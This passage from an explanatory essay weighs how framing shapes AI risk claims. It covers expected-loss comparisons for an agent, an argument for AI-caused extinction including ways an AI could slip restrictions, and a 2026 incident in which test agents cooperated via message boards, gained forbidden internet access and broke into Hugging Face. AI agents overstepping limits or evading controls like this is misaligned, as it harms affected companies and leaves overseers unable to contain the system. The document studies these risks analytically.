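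The next three checks change the expected loss. It is $0.8m using the firm's original list and $1.6m using this vendor's leak rate. If the analyst also adds a residual category with a 0.001 probability and a loss of $1,000m, it rises to $2.6m. The loss the agent adds then depends on the alternative it is compared with.

| What the analyst includes | Expected loss | Compared with no agent ($0) | Compared with the human team ($0.7m) | Compared with the rival agent ($1.1m) |
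|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original list | $0.8m | +$0.8m | +$0.1m | −$0.3m |
| The vendor's leak rate | $1.6m | +$1.6m | +$0.9m | +$0.5m |
| The vendor's leak rate and a residual category | $2.6m | +$2.6m | +$1.9m | +$1.5m |

The agent adds risk in every row when compared with no agent or with the human team. Compared with the rival agent, it reduces risk on the original list but adds risk on the other two sets of assumptions, so a manager choosing between the two vendors can't tell from these figures which agent is riskier.

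The bottom row is unfair to the agent because it includes the agent's unlisted incidents but not those of the alternatives. People can also cause incidents that their employers didn't foresee. If the human team's unlisted incidents also cost $1.0m a year on average, its total is $1.7m and the agent adds $0.9m instead of $1.9m. On the original list, the agent is only $0.1m worse than the team. That difference would disappear if the team were slightly more likely than the agent to cause an unlisted disaster, by 1 in 10,000 for a loss of $1,000m. Even the zero for "no agent" needs an allowance for unlisted losses. If the agent's job is to install security updates, a year in which nobody installs them could bring losses that the firm has not thought of.

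An analyst should also use the same kind of reference class for both vendors. If she judges her own vendor by its record, she should look for the rival's record too, rather than use an industry average. The $2.6m total is not an upper limit. It would be about $11.4m with the 0.98% that the uniform prior gave the residual category in the second check.

The choice of measure can matter too. Suppose the human team has a 0.7 probability of causing a $1m loss each year and never causes a larger one. Even in the table's bottom row, the agent has only a 0.202 probability of an incident, so a manager who wants to avoid incidents will call the team riskier, while one who fears a $500m loss will call the agent riskier. If the agent is instead compared with "no agent", and leaving the work undone causes no loss, everyone who prefers smaller losses must agree that the agent adds risk.

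The claim is therefore true compared with using no agent, as long as leaving the work undone does no damage. Compared with the human team, it holds for expected loss on these figures but might not hold if unlisted incidents were treated fairly. Compared with the rival agent, it is undecided. Adding risk is also not a sufficient reason to reject the agent. If the agent saves the firm $2m a year in wages for the human team, the firm gains a net $0.1m to $1.9m a year on average, though a firm that could not survive losing $500m might still keep the team.

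### "AI could cause human extinction"

Some people who say this mean only that AI is capable of causing extinction. Others mean that extinction from AI is likely enough to worry about, which is a claim about probability even if they don't give a number. The two claims need different evidence.

An actual intrusion showed that agents can hack other companies, but nobody would survive an extinction to use it as evidence. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that even indirect evidence typically requires someone to build powerful AI, which would increase the risk if the risk is real. They therefore ask how much theory could show, without taking a position on whether AI will cause extinction.

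The paper examines the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The hypothesis is named after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument for it has four steps.

1. People will specify an AI's goals imperfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define formally.
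2. An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources.
3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions would not hold a powerful enough AI. It could act through others, copy itself, break the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

Kasirzadeh retells a thought experiment of Marvin Minsky's that illustrates the second and third steps. An advanced AI has the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers because more computing power would help with the proof, not out of malice.

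To test such an argument, researchers need a model that contains whatever the argument relies on. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute about whether a rocket will reach the Moon. If someone objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the dispute, however accurate it is in other ways. They find five conditions that a model of the extinction argument must meet.

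| What the model must have | What fails the condition |
|---|---|
| An attempt to represent the real phenomenon with some accuracy | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |
| Human concerns that are not built in as basic elements | A model in which the AI's two actions are "help" and "harm" |
| Surroundings that the AI can modify or dismantle almost completely | An online conference venue whose parts do nothing |
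| Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| At least one way around restrictions, such as other agents that respond flexibly or the ability to make copies | A model that has none of these |

A model that meets all five conditions will be complicated. To prove anything with it, experts would also have to find a near-optimal strategy for the AI and show that it is near-optimal. They can do that for toy problems and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world. Each condition makes the task harder, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the dynamics behind extinction, whether or not the risk is real. A model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments.

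If they are right, the lack of a rigorous demonstration is poor evidence that AI can't cause extinction, because there would be no demonstration whether or not it can. For the same reason, people who find the four steps persuasive can't claim that anyone has verified them. Even a proof wouldn't show that extinction will happen, because the hypothesis concerns an AI that can optimise without limit, and Kovarik and colleagues don't assume that anyone will build one. They also set aside other routes to extinction, such as a person deliberately using AI to build a weapon.

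The Hugging Face intrusion supports part of the fourth step. The agents broke restrictions in their surroundings by working through other agents. But OpenAI had reduced these restrictions for a test, and its staff began stopping the agents on 19 July. Nothing about the intrusion suggests that the agents could have resisted determined efforts to shut them down, or that a larger intrusion would have threatened human survival.

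"Could" is ambiguous here. If it means that nobody has ruled extinction out, the claim is true, but it only describes what people know. If it means that AI systems have a disposition to cause extinction in circumstances that might really arise, the claim passes the first check only if the four steps or some other argument is sound. People have good reason to call a glass fragile because they have seen many others break, but no comparable experience supports the claim about AI. The arguments make it reasonable to take the possibility seriously, but they don't establish it.

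Under the second check, the claim depends on which paths to catastrophe an analyst lists. Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or unrecoverable decline. The decisive hypothesis is that catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superhuman AI seizing control. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, and lost jobs, gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

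The accumulative path means analysts should also count how much AI raises the chance that other shocks lead to collapse. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a decisive AI catastrophe this century and a 20% chance of a severe shock from another source, such as a war. Without AI, 1% of such shocks would lead to unrecoverable collapse, but in a society weakened by AI, 6% would. The probability that a shock happens and leads to collapse then rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. If the decisive catastrophe and the collapse can't both happen, the total probability of either is 2.2%.

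| What the analyst counts as AI's share | Existential risk from AI |
|---|---|
| Decisive events | 1.0% |
| Decisive events and the extra collapses that AI makes possible | 2.0% |
| Decisive events and every collapse of the weakened society | 2.2% |

All three figures follow from the same beliefs about the world. An analyst who lists only decisive events would classify the collapse under "war" and miss AI's contribution. She could also miss it by studying disinformation, cyberattacks, and unemployment separately, since none would be an existential catastrophe alone. Some people might survive the collapse, so even the 2.2% figure is not a probability of extinction.

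The third check is what the 1% and the 6% are based on. No reference class fits well. One candidate is past technologies that transformed society, none of which killed everyone. With 20 such technologies, the uniform prior from the second check gives the next one a 4.5% chance of causing extinction, and with 200 it gives 0.5%. The difference comes entirely from how finely the analyst divides up the history of technology. The record is also biased, because if an earlier technology had caused extinction, nobody would be here to count it. Few of those technologies could pursue goals, the feature that most worries readers of Kovarik and colleagues who accept the four steps.

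The fourth check separates causing extinction from making it more likely overall. AI might help prevent extinction from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic. If it carried a 1% risk of its own but halved a 3% risk from everything else, it would lower the total from 3% to about 2.5%. "AI could cause human extinction" would still be true, just as a seat belt can kill someone in a rare accident while making car travel safer. The size of the loss also depends on who is counted. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people alive now. Some philosophers also count the people who would otherwise have been born, and if there were 100 billion of them, the expected loss would be more than thirteen times as large. Others deny that people who never exist lose anything.

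No positive probability of extinction passes the fifth check as a minimum that every reasonable assessor must accept. After months of argument, the estimates of specialists and superforecasters still differed by a factor of about eight, and someone who doubts several of the four steps could reasonably give a much lower figure than either group. However, an assessor who gives a probability of exactly zero needs an argument that AI cannot cause extinction, not just the observation that it hasn't happened. The numerical claim is therefore a credence, which can be better or worse supported. It means little unless the person who gives it also specifies the period, the paths to catastrophe, and what they assume people will do to prevent it.

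### "AI risk is only a matter of framing"

The same checks apply to people who dismiss all three claims as framing, and the first check counts heavily against them. Intruders had access to Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, regardless of which outcomes, probabilities, or baseline anyone chose. OpenAI's response changed the situation, not just its description. It isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and strengthened its security.

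The next three checks give the framing view more support. The same beliefs about catastrophe gave an existential risk of 1.0%, 2.0%, or 2.2%, and the same intrusion gave participation rates from below 1% to 58%. Whether the firm's agent adds or reduces risk can depend on which alternative it is compared with. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as *the* risk of AI leaves out the choice behind it. But a critic who points this out has shown only that the figure was incomplete, because once the analyst says which deaths, agents, or alternatives she counted, others can check whether she counted correctly.

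The word "only" is indefensible under the fifth check. Tests and events have settled whether Mythos 5.1's weights can do skilled hacking work and whether agents can break into another company, even for assessors with very different priors and values. The framing view is strongest for extinction, where there has been no such test. Even there, it gives more reason to doubt the number than to conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

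Frames can also affect how much risk there is, though not in the way the framing view suggests. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden access to the internet. The people who led the response to a related security incident in early July did not recognise how much this mattered. They closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the message board, and OpenAI resumed its tests. Within days, the agents had set up another board. OpenAI's leaders seem to have worked from a list of outcomes that left out agents cooperating on an attack. Kaplan and Garrick would say that the company lacked the safeguard of awareness.

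In the notation A(c, F), F is an outside assessor's frame, while the frame of the people running the system is part of the circumstances c, because it influences which safeguards they build. The agents would have been just as likely to get out if a journalist had described the same tests differently, but they might not have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI's security staff had put cooperation between agents on their list in May.
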